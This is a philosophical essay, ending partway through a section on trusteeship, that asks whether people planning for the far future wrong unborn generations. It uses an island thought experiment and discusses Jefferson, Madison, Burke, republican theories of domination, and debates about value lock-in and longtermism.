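# Planning for the far future, the preferences of future generations, and the case for value lock-in

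## The objection and what it is aimed at

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is the top priority, while weak longtermism holds that it is one of several. Schmidt (2023) notes in *The Freedom of Future People* that some longtermists count all future value, while others look only a few hundred or a few thousand years ahead. Much of the case for longtermism rests on how many people could live in the future. The estimates Schmidt cites start at 10¹⁴ and run as high as 10⁴⁵ if humanity settles space or creates artificial persons.

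A common objection is that people who plan for the far future act on their own values and cannot ask those who will live with the results. Writers have taken four positions in response: that the living have no right to rule the unborn, that they should act as trustees, that they should keep later choices open, and that they should fix some values in advance. Some people propose fixing values as a way to protect those who come later, even though it seems to be what the objection condemns.

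To distinguish the options, suppose three hundred people settle an uninhabited island that no ship will reach again for centuries. Before they unload, they argue about what to leave their descendants and propose three plans.

- Under plan A the founders fix a way of life. They write a charter that prescribes the faith, the language, the work of each family and the rules of marriage, and they set up schools and courts to keep it going.
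- Under plan B they fix one ban and one rule. Nobody may own another person, and two-thirds of the adults may change anything else. Later islanders may not touch the ban or the two-thirds rule.
- Under plan C they fix nothing. They leave houses, fields and tools, and no charter.

Even the founders who choose plan C pick the harbour and teach their children a language, so they will have some effect on what later islanders want.

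### The argument and its three versions

Stated as an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. A plan for the far future settles matters that will govern the lives of people who do not exist yet.
2. The planners decide how to settle those matters by their own values.
3. The people who will live with the result cannot take part in the decision.
4. It is wrong to settle such matters for other people, by one's own values, when those people cannot take part.
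5. So it is wrong to carry out plans of this kind.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is nearly trivial, because planners can act only on the values they hold, although those may include a wish to give later people whatever they turn out to want. Premise 1 is false of plan C, and may be false of many more plans if the living cannot bind distant generations at all. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which people accept for different reasons.

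On the knowledge version, premise 4 holds because we do not know what future people will want, and so are likely to choose badly for them. On the consent version, it holds because future people have not agreed to the plan and cannot. On the power version, it holds because the living have no right to rule the unborn, even if they would rule wisely.

It is easy to switch from one version of the objection to another without noticing. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that our 19th-century ancestors had the power to shape our world and used it to lock in their gender roles, colonial hierarchies and attitudes to animals. The essay also warns that good intentions could lead to harmful lock-in of this sort. The example is persuasive partly because those values are bad. If the ancestors had locked in only a ban on slavery,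 someone who holds the knowledge version would have little to complain about, since the ancestors guessed right, but someone who holds the power version would have the same complaint as before. The essay also argues that the less certain we are about future desires, the less right we have to act on them. That makes sense on the knowledge version, but on the power version we had no such right to begin with, and better forecasts would not give us one.

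So an answer to one version of the objection may leave the others unanswered. If the island's founders had a perfect forecast of what their descendants will want and wrote plan A to match, the knowledge version would no longer apply, but the descendants would still have agreed to nothing. They would also still live under the founders' charter, which is what a republican philosopher objects to. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes freedom in the Roman tradition as a secure independence of other people's wishes, which a slave lacks however much latitude the master allows. On this view, the founders dominate their descendants even if they happen to prescribe what everybody wants.

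Agreement does not settle everything either. People can agree to a plan whose author has no idea what they want, much as they do when they sign a blank cheque. People who agree to have a master are also still under that master's authority. Giving up power does not remove ignorance. Under plan C the founders claim no authority over anyone, but they still have to place the harbour without knowing where later islanders would like it.

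The power version of the objection is especially strong between generations. Among people alive at the same time, power shifts, and the weaker party may one day become the stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the imbalance between the living and later people as permanent. The living can change later people's circumstances and even their desires, while remote future people can neither improve nor worsen the lives of those alive now.

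### Wants, interests and agreement

The obvious reply to the knowledge version is that planners know enough. In *The Futurity Problem* (1978), Gregory Kavka concedes that we cannot know in detail what future people will desire, but argues that we do know their basic needs, which he lists as food, air, space to move in and fuel to run machines. People must meet those needs before they can satisfy most of their other desires. He compares us to a young adult thinking about retirement. She cannot tell whether she will want to travel, volunteer or drink beer, but she can be confident that she will want health, food and shelter, so it is prudent to save for them.

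Kavka's argument seems right but limited. It supports founders who keep the spring clean and store seed, but not founders who want to prescribe a faith. Even his short list has an item that might become outdated, since how much fuel people need depends on what machines they have. The larger limit is that a young woman who saves is making decisions for herself, which she clearly has the authority to do, while the founders are making decisions for other people. Kavka has shown that the founders could know enough to do this well, but that doesn't answer the consent and power versions of the objection.

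His reply moves from preferences, which are what people want, to interests, which are whatever makes their lives go better or worse, whether or not they have it in mind. Joel Feinberg relies on the same shift in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He writes that we have no idea who will be living here in five centuries, but whoever they are, they will have an interest in living space, fertile soil and fresh air, and we can affect that interest now. For Feinberg, this is enough to make talk of their rights coherent. A plan can therefore ignore what future people prefer and still serve their interests well.

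The problem is that somebody has to decide what the interests are. Soil and air are easy cases. The forum essay on meddling describes a harder one, in which our descendants think the best life is spent in a digital pod, in a simulated world with an artificial partner. They prefer this life, but we and they would disagree about whether it is in their interest. A planner who steers history away from the pods for our descendants' good is again relying on her own values.

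Theories of rights divide in a related way. On the will theory, a person has a right against someone only if they can exercise it, by demanding or waiving what the other owes. Future people cannot do either, so on this view they have no rights against us. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest, even if the holder cannot press the claim. Someone who finds the interest theory natural will probably think that caring well for future people answers much of the objection. Someone drawn to the will theory may deny that future people have rights against us but still feel that planning for them is troubling because they cannot speak for themselves.

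Consent can also be divided into two kinds. Actual consent is something a real person gives at some moment and could have refused. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated ideal conditions. *Justice and Future Generations* sets out the core of the best-known model, by the philosopher John Rawls, in which the principles of justice are those that rational agents would agree to from a position of equality, while ignorant of certain facts. Suppose the islanders do not know which generation they will be born into, or as whom. They would very likely accept the ban on slavery, because any of them might turn out to be a slave, but they would be much less likely to accept a single compulsory faith. Hypothetical consent therefore supports the ban in plan B and counts against the charter in plan A. This is useful, but it shows only which rules are fair. An islander who complains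 that nobody asked her is still right, even if she would have agreed.

The non-identity problem also complicates any complaint that future people might make about how we treated them. Our choices affect which people will exist, because even a small change in when or with whom someone conceives produces a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates this with a case from Derek Parfit. A community uses up its natural resources, and after two centuries the quality of life falls sharply. Yet the people living then would probably never have been born if the community had conserved, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made them worse off. Similarly, an islander who hates the marriage rules of plan A owes her existence to them. The problem is most serious for complaints of the form "you left me worse off than I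 would have been". A complaint about being ruled does not make that comparison, at least on its face, so the power version may be less exposed to the problem.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is, roughly, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future that was previously open becomes very unlikely to change. In value lock-in, that feature is the values that guide whoever holds power. Authors disagree about the exact definition.

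Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, introduced lock-in in *The Precipice* (2020) as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) quotes his wording but uses a different definition, based on uncertainty. The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make extremely durable institutions feasible. It defines lock-in as an event before which it is notably uncertain how some feature will turn out in the long run, and after which far fewer outcomes have any real probability. For global value lock-in, the outcomes are the values that powerful actors might adopt. The event narrows many possible values to a much smaller set, with very little chance that any powerful actor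 later adopts a value outside it. The paper applies the term when this lasts for at least millions of years, so the island is a very small model of what it describes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define the uncertainty here as the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still treating things like the weather as chance. A charter is therefore not locked in just because its founders feel sure it will last.

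Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's definition because "impossible to change" raises the question of who could make the change. Suppose the schools of plan A work so well that after five generations no islander wants another faith. The islanders could meet tomorrow and abolish their faith, but they never will. To apply Ord's wording, one must first decide whether an option that nobody is disposed to take is a real option. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say such questions are often hard to answer, for instance when someone has created entities so that they disprefer certain changes. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* page has the same problem, since it defines value lock-in as a state in which the governing values "can no longer be altered". Ord clearly had contented populations in mind. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions on the forum LessWrong, reports his category of a "desired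 dystopia", whose people want the world they have although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. The island case is simple under the uncertainty definition, because the chance of a new faith is tiny and so the current one counts as locked in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their simple definition does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind. The ban on slavery could come about in either way. In one history, the founders write it on the first night and forbid anyone to reopen it. In another, the islanders argue about ownership for three centuries, end up firmly against slavery, and could reopen the matter in any year. Slavery may be equally unlikely to return in both, yet an objector would complain only about the founders'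 unalterable ban. A low probability of change is a good measure of how firmly something is in place, but it leaves out who put it there and whether anyone may still revise it. The consent and power versions of the objection are about those two questions.

What the planners fix also matters. They can fix a particular outcome, right, ban or way of life, which is content lock-in, or only how later people may decide and change things, which is procedural lock-in. Plan A fixes only content, and plan B fixes one item of each kind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include both kinds in their list of goals that future institutions might preserve, which includes democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and reverence for a particular religion. They think it plausibly good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as voting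 or moral reflection, and they say that building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in more specific values.

Procedure is less neutral than it sounds. Once the island has 300 adults, a two-thirds rule lets 101 of them keep a law that the other 199 want to repeal, so the rule favours the laws the founders left in place. There is still a strong case for calling plan B gentler than plan A, but the two plans differ only in degree.

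### Constitutions, endowments and buried waste

People bound their successors long before the term "longtermist" existed. A constitution that is hard to amend keeps later majorities from deciding some questions, and Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) ask whether the dead can use such documents to subject later generations to their will. A donor who endows a perpetual foundation still directs money after death, to purposes the living might not have chosen.

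Nuclear waste requires planning over a much longer period. Tondel and Lindahl (2019), in *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, consider 100,000 years. Storing the waste so that later generations can take it out again may respect their wishes, but Nagra, the Swiss organisation responsible for disposing of radioactive waste, points out that an open repository also leaves them to monitor and maintain it, and makes them share the responsibility if the decision turns out badly. Sealing the repository spares them the work but takes away much of the choice.

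Every way of handling the waste affects later people. If the objection applied to every act that affects them, it would condemn both sealing the repository and leaving it open, and so could not guide the choice. It needs a narrower target, and republican writers offer one. *Power and future people's freedom* defines intergenerational domination as future people's vulnerability to earlier people's capacity to interfere with them. It concludes that greenhouse gas emissions do not amount to domination, because being hurt by climate change is different from being subject to that capacity. On this reading, the emitters may gravely wrong their descendants, but not in the way the founders do when they write a charter for people who will never be able to answer them.

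## The case that the living have no right to rule the unborn

If the living have no right to rule the unborn, a wise plan for the far future is as objectionable as a foolish one. Political writers argued that the living have no such right long before anyone planned for millions of years. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation may not bind another. He was then the American minister in Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution. His premise, which he called self-evident, was that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy what it yields without owning it. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, describes the idea as a cliché by then, but Jefferson concluded from it that every law has an expiry date.

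### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson begins with debt. He argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and that no man has a natural right to leave debts charged on it. If he did, he could spend the income of several generations in one lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs usually pay their parents' debts, but Jefferson thinks this is only because their society's law attaches the debt to the inheritance. When a whole generation gives way to the next, there is no higher society to make such a law for both. He concludes that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another.

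To work out how long a debt may run, he first imagines people who are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real populations gain and lose members daily, so he instead sets the deadline at the date by which most of the adults alive when the debt began have died. To find it, he takes the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths and supposes a society in which that many people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. This society would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years.

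Jefferson uses an example to show the purpose of the limit. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed money in Genoa, paid no interest for 19 years, promised 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after, and squandered the money. That rate is almost exactly equal to 5 per cent interest on the original loan plus 19 years of unpaid compound interest. The lenders would therefore get a normal return, while the whole debt would be left to people who had no part in the deal. Jefferson says those people would owe nothing.

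He applies the same limit to laws, since governments deal only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both. A constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and anyone who enforces it for longer acts by force and not by right. A legislature may therefore abolish hereditary offices or take back land that donors gave to churches and hospitals in perpetuity, and any compensation to the holders is a matter of generosity. On the island, plan B would do no better than plan A, because the ban on slavery would lapse in year 19 along with the compulsory faith.

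The philosopher and mathematician Condorcet, who knew Jefferson in Paris, made almost the same calculation for constitutions that year. He got about 20 years if people come of age at 21, and 18 if they come of age at 25. McLean (2009), in *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions*, thinks the two passages are so similar that the men probably wrote them together.

Under this calculation, a law lapses after 19 years, when half the original adults have died. In a population of constant size, newcomers then make up half of the adults alive, so just before the law lapses, about half the adults are living under a law they never voted on. *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2016) reports that Shai Agmon makes this objection and also argues that people who voted against the law did not agree to it either. Condorcet argued that the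 outvoted had already accepted that the majority would decide, so everyone counts as having approved. Without that assumption, 19 years is too long. If a law passes by 60 per cent to 40, its surviving supporters lose their majority once more than one in six of them has died. Condorcet's argument also doesn't cover people who turn 21 in the law's second year, since they had no part in the original vote.

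Agmon thinks this undermines any defence of Jefferson's rule that depends on consent, and he seems right. But the power version doesn't require each person's consent. Jefferson can say that he never promised each person a veto, and that he chose 19 years because most of the people who made the law are dead by then.

Jefferson argues that laws should expire even if later people can repeal the ones they dislike, and he gives two reasons. First, anybody who offers repeal as a substitute has already granted that later people have a right to be free of the law. Second, repeal is much harder than it sounds. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the councils, and bribery corrupts them. These obstacles favour whichever side has to do nothing, which under a rule of repeal is the side that likes the old law.

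Thomas Paine reached a similar view in *Rights of Man* (1791), but did not propose that laws expire. He was answering Edmund Burke, who had defended the English settlement of 1688, in which Parliament pledged the obedience of its posterity for ever. Paine replied that no generation owns the generations that follow it, just as no man owns another. He accepted that old laws could remain in force, because he took a failure to repeal them as the consent of the living. He objected to laws that were meant to be unrepealable. Article 28 of the French Declaration of Rights of 1793 likewise gives a people a permanent right to change its constitution and denies that one generation can subject future generations to its laws.

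### Madison's reply

Madison answers Jefferson with three objections in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790. He first points out that nature gave the living the earth only in its natural state, and that the improvements on it came from the dead. He thinks people who benefit from those improvements owe something for them, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. Some debts also benefit later generations. A nation that borrows to repel an invasion spares its descendants a conquest, and 19 years may not be long enough to repay the money. By Madison's test, the living should not owe more than the dead provided for them.

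This seems to defeat the claim that later people owe nothing for what earlier people did, but it gives the founders of plan A little support. Islanders who use the harbour may well owe a share of its cost, but it hardly follows that they must keep the founders' faith. They never asked for the harbour and cannot give it back, and doing people a favour they didn't request does not normally entitle you to decide whom they marry. Madison's test is also about money, and it is hard to see how anyone would calculate how much housing would compensate for a compulsory religion. He admits that few of the burdens nations inherit would pass his test.

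His second objection is that a constitution remade every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age and encourage factions, and it might leave the country with no government if the new one were late. Letting ordinary laws expire would be worse, because most property rights depend on them and would all lapse at once. People who wanted the old distribution back would then fight people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and give an advantage to the shrewd.

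Madison's case against letting every law lapse on a schedule is convincing. Iñigo González-Ricoy, in the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, also finds insurmountable problems with sunset clauses, which end a provision on a set date unless people renew it, though he thinks regular constitutional conventions could work under certain conditions. But Madison's argument here is about the harm an expiring legal system would do. He gives later generations good reasons not to want one, but he doesn't show that their ancestors may decide the matter for them.

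Madison's third objection is about tacit consent. He argues that a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement people make for convenience, rather than from the law of nature, and that this first agreement has to be unanimous. A child born later had no part in it, so majority votes do not bind her unless her silence counts as agreement. Without tacit consent, whenever someone came of age the whole society would have to pass every law again unanimously or get her express assent to majority rule. Jefferson needs majority rule to calculate his 19 years, so he cannot easily reject tacit consent and keep the calculation.

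This argument gives much less support to locking values in. Madison infers assent only "where no positive dissent appears", which is reasonable only when dissent could have some effect. Under plan B's two-thirds rule, a law stands even if 199 of 300 adults object to it. Silence about a rule that nobody can change is also weak evidence of assent, since objecting would be pointless. The islanders cannot even show their dissent by leaving. So tacit consent can support an old law that people are free to change, as Paine allowed, but it does not seem to support one they cannot change.

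Madison wanted to keep Jefferson's principle in a weaker form. He wrote that he would be pleased to see it announced in American politics as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop that generation from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors, though he had little hope of that. In this form, the principle would require planners to justify what they pass on, but existing laws would remain in force.

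### Lewis on making one's descendants

Jefferson and Madison both assume that each generation arrives with a will of its own. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, considers what would happen if it did not in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), three lectures on education. He argues that what we call man's power over nature is power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. Each generation has such power over its successors, and limits its predecessors' power to the extent that it alters what they left and rebels against tradition. If one generation gained the power, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, Lewis argues, everyone who lived later would be subject to that power. They might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have already decided how they would use them.

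Lewis concludes that human power would be greatest in a single dominant age rather than simply growing from one generation to the next. The age with the most control over its descendants would very likely also be the most free of tradition, and so the least subject to its ancestors. People living near the end of history would have many powerful predecessors and few successors. For the sake of argument, Lewis places the dominant age in the hundredth century AD. Only a small minority of that generation would hold the power, so a few hundred people would rule billions upon billions.

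Lewis's argument depends on someone being able to shape people this completely, which he does not show. If someone could, neither Jefferson's remedy nor Madison's would help much. Under plan A, an expiry date every 19 years would achieve nothing if the schools had succeeded, because the islanders would vote the charter back each time. Madison could not learn much from their agreement either, because the founders had produced it.

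A harder problem for Lewis is separating teaching from conditioning, since every generation shapes its children. He thinks a teacher may initiate pupils into a tradition that binds the teacher too, whereas a conditioner stands outside any tradition and moulds people as he chooses. But founders who believe the faith they prescribe seem to pass this test, because they are initiating their descendants into it. Their descendants still have no more say than if the founders had picked a religion at random.

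Michael Rose draws a different lesson from the fact that we cannot avoid influencing future generations. According to the editors of the Intergenerational Justice Review, he thinks the demand for their full self-determination is self-contradictory and impossible to meet. He recommends "reflective paternalism", which means bringing their interests into today's decisions and making sure that the constitution provides for democratic self-determination. Rose is surely right that some influence is unavoidable. But we do not usually think parents are entitled to choose their daughter's husband just because they cannot avoid shaping her tastes, so unavoidable influence alone does not seem to give us the right to decide for future generations.

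### Domination by people who are dead

Republican philosophers call any uncontrolled power over other people domination, and they object to it even when nobody abuses it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report that some republicans extend this objection across generations, because earlier people have uncontrolled power to influence later lives. John Nolt, Patrick Taylor Smith, Corey Katz and Ludvig Beckman have written about the idea.

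Beckman observes in *Power and future people's freedom* that Nolt rejects Pettit's definition of domination and adopts a broader one, while Smith says that his own account does not depend on which definition one picks. Beckman keeps Pettit's definition, which is why he denies that polluters dominate their descendants. He gives the example of a doomsday device set to go off at random. Even before it explodes, the device interferes with everyone in range because it takes away the option of a life without fear. But nobody can decide whether to use it, so nobody is subject to anyone's power. Carbon dioxide in the air seems similar in this respect.

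Beckman argues that under certain conditions a constitution can amount to domination of future people. He thinks even provisions meant to protect them from climate change are more likely to add to their domination than to shield them from it. In his notes, he mentions an opposing argument from the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who points out that a constitution is hard for anyone to amend, including the people who adopt it. On this argument, if that rigidity is justified among contemporaries, say because it protects minorities, we have to accept it between generations too. Beckman answers that he is asking whether rigidity is domination, not whether it might be justified. So one could agree with him and still think a rigid bill of rights is justified.

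It is also unclear who dominates the islanders. The founders are dead by the time anybody lives under their charter, and dead people cannot interfere with anyone. In the fifth generation, other islanders teach the faith and punish apostates. One could say that the founders held the power when they wrote the charter and that their descendants live with its effects, but it is perhaps better to say that the founders set some of their descendants over the rest and gave the rest no way to remove them.

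The ban on slavery in plan B is a difficult case for this theory. It prevents later islanders from dominating one another in the most obvious way, but an unalterable ban is also an exercise of the founders' power. A republican who wants as little domination as possible can accept the ban. One who thinks we must never dominate anyone could probably accept it only by arguing that a ban on owning people takes away nothing except a power to dominate. That seems a good argument, but it covers very few of the things people might want to lock in. It would not cover a religion, a language or an economic system.

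Schmidt and Barrett raise the same choice between promoting freedom and respecting it. They suggest that if we should promote freedom, concern for future people's freedom may change what longtermists aim for without counting against longtermism itself. If we should respect freedom instead, that could rule out some plans no matter how much freedom they would produce.

### Whether today's governments rule future people

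Political philosophers call a government legitimate if it has a right to rule, which means at least that it is permitted to use its power. John (2022), in *Chronopolitanism*, argues that the most promising accounts of legitimacy imply that states owe legitimacy to future generations as well as to present citizens. As Schmidt and Barrett summarise his reasoning, a state needs to legitimate itself because it stands in a certain relation to the people it rules, such as coercion, domination or subordination. Theorists disagree about which relation matters, but John thinks that, whichever it is, a present state also stands in that relation to future people. If so, the state has to legitimate its rule over them too.

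John wants to broaden longtermism and does not mean this as an attack on it. Schmidt and Barrett point out that if legitimacy requires some representation for future people, it might even require longtermist institutions. But it is not obvious how a state could meet this demand. Future people cannot consent, and whether hypothetical consent or their later endorsement could replace actual consent is a separate question.

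According to Schmidt and Barrett, Beckman denies that present governments rule future people at all, because future people can repeal or modify the laws we pass. Beckman develops the point in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025) against Gosseries, who holds that today's decisions govern future people. Beckman answers that placing a burden on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. A mill that fouls a river, for instance, burdens the village downstream but does not rule it. For Beckman, the relevant condition is de facto authority, which means roughly that people in practice treat someone's commands as binding. He thinks this is unlikely ever to hold between generations.

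This reply is persuasive for ordinary laws. If the islanders keep an old fishing law that they could repeal at any time, the living give it force. The reply also somewhat weakens Jefferson's complaint that repeal is hard, because most of the obstacles he lists, such as factions, bribery and self-interest, are things that living people do to one another.

Beckman's reply would not hold under lock-in, because it depends on later people's ability to undo what we do. A person who locks in values hopes that later people will be unable to undo it, or at least will never try. If the island's charter came with an institution strong enough to defeat every attempt to change it, the islanders would have to obey rules that the founders chose and that they could not repeal. That looks very much like the authority that Beckman considers unlikely. His judgment that it is unlikely is partly a forecast about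 how long institutions can bind people, which is an empirical question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's paper on lock-in gives one reason to doubt the forecast, since they think artificial general intelligence would make extremely durable institutions feasible.

Plan A's contented islanders are a harder case. They could repeal the charter tomorrow, so by Beckman's earlier argument nobody rules them. But they all treat the charter as binding, which suggests that it has de facto authority over them. The island that argued about slavery for three centuries is an easier case. Beckman's reply works there because the islanders are following their own decision and remain free to reopen the question. The reply fails when people have lost the power to revise a rule, and perhaps also when somebody has brought them up never to use it.

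This leaves longtermists with a dilemma about some of their plans. Planners do not rule later people who can easily undo a plan, but such a plan may not last long enough to matter. A plan that later people cannot undo will last, but then the charge of ruling them holds. Preventing human extinction mostly avoids this problem. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, could affect everyone who lives afterwards without dictating how they live. The power version is therefore a much stronger objection to setting the values and institutions of the far future than to preventing extinction.

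### Legislators and colonists

The philosopher Eric Schliesser brings this charge against William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book-length case for longtermism. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may set, and he wants good values to be in place if it does. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to act as "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. He adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. Since the people who locked values in were mostly imperialists, colonialists and religious monopolists, he thinks we should be wary of joining what he calls "team lock-in".

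MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, but that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better. Schliesser (2023), who quotes this passage in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, grants that MacAskill has good intentions and proposes nothing improper. But Schliesser objects that even this is a programme for everybody, that neither the living nor the unborn have authorised it, and that it assumes people ought to be open-minded. Real moral pluralism, he says, would have to tolerate people who are closed-minded and wary of moral risk, and who may find MacAskill's ends repugnant. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that our basic interest is more in not having to serve ends we find repugnant than in choosing our own.

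The point about pluralism is good, and it also applies to proposals to lock in only openness. An islander who wants a settled faith for her grandchildren would lose something under a charter that guarantees permanent moral exploration. The charge of legislating without authority is less convincing as it stands, because it would apply to almost every reformer. MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery, and nobody had authorised the Quakers to change humanity's values either. They argued, and other people were free to ignore them. The charge would hold only if longtermists went beyond persuasion and settled something that other people could not later reopen.

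A self-described longtermist makes a similar complaint, comparing planning for the far future to colonisation. Most people try to influence events only within the lifetimes of their grandchildren, while longtermists try to influence what happens much later. The people alive then will have their own concerns and may find them incompatible with the changes longtermists locked in. They will inherit the results of a trade that only the longtermists chose. The author sees a resemblance to the European colonists of North America, who saw a vast resource that others wanted to use differently, knew that those others could not stop them, and believed that their own way would be better for everyone. The author argues that telling the public what is coming does not make this right, just as Columbus would not have been in the right if he had warned the native chiefs, given them some rifles and waited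 200 years.

The analogy with the colonization of North America shows why good intentions and fair warning are no excuse, but it fits less well in other ways. The colonists could have stayed at home, whereas every generation has to leave something to the next. The people of North America were also already living there and could say what they had lost, while future people have no earlier way of life for us to destroy. The comparison may fit living people better, and the author partly makes this move. If transformative AI arrives within a few decades, many of those who have to live with what longtermists did beforehand will be the longtermists' own friends, relatives and fellow citizens, who already have plans that somebody could ask them about.

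The author does not think longtermists should stop planning. To remove every trace of colonialism, they would have to plan no further ahead than whoever plans least, which would mean hardly planning at all. And if everyone with scruples about this gave up, they would leave the future to people without any. The author's tentative answer is to keep options open for later generations, but is uncomfortable that this seems to rule out permanently eliminating anything, including tuberculosis and battery farming. The worry about unscrupulous rivals also begins an argument for locking in good values before someone else locks in bad ones, but on its own it only supports stopping those rivals. If an unscrupulous group is about to fix the island's charter for ever, the other islanders have every reason to stop them, but they could do that without writing a permanent charter of their own.

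## The case for acting as trustees of future people

If the living cannot avoid having power over later people, they might at least use it for those people's benefit, as a trustee does in law. A trustee owns property but must manage it for somebody else, often because that person is too young to manage it or has not been born. She can act without the beneficiary's agreement and does not take the beneficiary's orders. So if we are trustees for future people, their inability to consent is no longer an obvious reason to stop planning for them.

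### What the law of trusts requires

The law professor Jeffrey Gaba (2003), in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust*, describes a trust as having three parties. The settlor creates the trust and states its purpose, the trustee legally owns and manages the property, and the beneficiaries benefit from it. The trustee's duty of loyalty requires her to put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of her own. Her duty of prudence requires her to spread risks and make the property productive, so leaving it idle is usually a breach. If there are several beneficiaries, or several generations of them, she must be impartial and give due regard to each. She must also keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries, who can take her to court. A court will step in if she acts dishonestly or beyond the bounds of reasonable judgment, but not merely because it would have chosen differently.

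A charitable trust is a better model for our relationship to future people than a family trust. It can serve an undefined group, it can last indefinitely, and public officials can enforce it. So the comparison doesn't fail just because nobody can name the beneficiaries and none of them can sue. The trustee's duty of loyalty also carries over easily.

The duties of prudence and impartiality also carry over, but they leave much undecided. Gaba points out that a trustee may normally sell or alter what she holds if this serves the trust's purpose. If she holds an oil well, she must either share out the proceeds over time or sell it and buy something that lasts. Trust law therefore allows us to burn all the oil, provided we invest enough of the proceeds in things later people can use. The living are beneficiaries as well as trustees, so they may draw on the property themselves, and "due regard"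 for later generations does not specify how much they must leave.

The duty to account mostly fails for future people, because they cannot inspect our records while there is still time to stop us, and any official who does so on their behalf is another living person.

Gaba thinks a deeper problem is the lack of a settlor, the person who decides to create a trust and sets its terms. Nobody obvious has put the earth in trust. If God did, or if each generation implicitly does so for the next, then the theology or the agreement explains what we owe, and calling the result a trust adds nothing. Gaba believes he has moral obligations to his dog but does not conclude that he holds his assets in trust for it. He seems right that the trust cannot be the source of the duty. This matters less to someone who already accepts, for other reasons, that we should look after later people and only wants to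 know what sort of power that gives us.

The lack of a settlor creates another problem, because the island's founders would gladly take that role. They could leave the land to the next generation in trust, on the condition that everyone keep the faith. A trustee's first duty is to the settlor's purpose, so each generation would then have to impose plan A on its children. People use trusts partly to control property after they die, which is one reason the law limits how long most private trusts may last. If trusteeship is to answer the objection, its purpose must come from something other than the founders' tastes.

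### Burke's representative and Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician and writer, had two distinct ideas about trusteeship. He put forward the first in a speech on 3 November 1774, when Bristol had just elected him to Parliament and a colleague had spoken in favour of letting voters give their members binding instructions. Burke said that a representative should always prefer his constituents' interest to his own, but should not sacrifice his judgment to them (the University of Chicago Press reprints the speech). A delegate, by contrast, votes as his constituents tell him to. People who do not exist yet cannot give instructions, so a planner can represent them only as a trustee.

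But Burke's constituents could dismiss him, which future people cannot do to us. According to an editor's note to Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he went against their wishes on issues such as trade with Ireland, and by 1780 he could see he would lose. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The editor thinks Burke may well have been right on these issues and the voters wrong, but they could still dismiss him.

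The second idea comes from *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke argues that the state is a partnership among the living, the dead and the unborn, because its purposes take many generations to achieve. Partners in the coffee trade may dissolve their partnership whenever they like, but the living are only one partner among several in the state and may not scrap what they inherited just because it suits them. This idea gives the living less freedom, whereas the first gives the representative more freedom from the people he serves.

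Burke's partnership is a good reason not to use everything up, but it does not easily answer the charge of ruling the unborn. The dead are partners too, and unlike the unborn, they have left written instructions. The founders of plan A could say that they are exercising a partner's rights when they ask their descendants to keep the faith. Burke's image gives no way to settle a disagreement between the partners, and the living have to speak for both the dead and the unborn.

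### Options, votes and responsibility

Edith Brown Weiss (1984), in *The Planetary Trust*, proposed that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones and is also a beneficiary of that trust. In a later chapter for the United Nations University, *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, she quotes Burke on the partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, but gives the dead no special say. She argues that a generation that did not know when it would live would want to receive the earth in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation had it, with equally good access to it.

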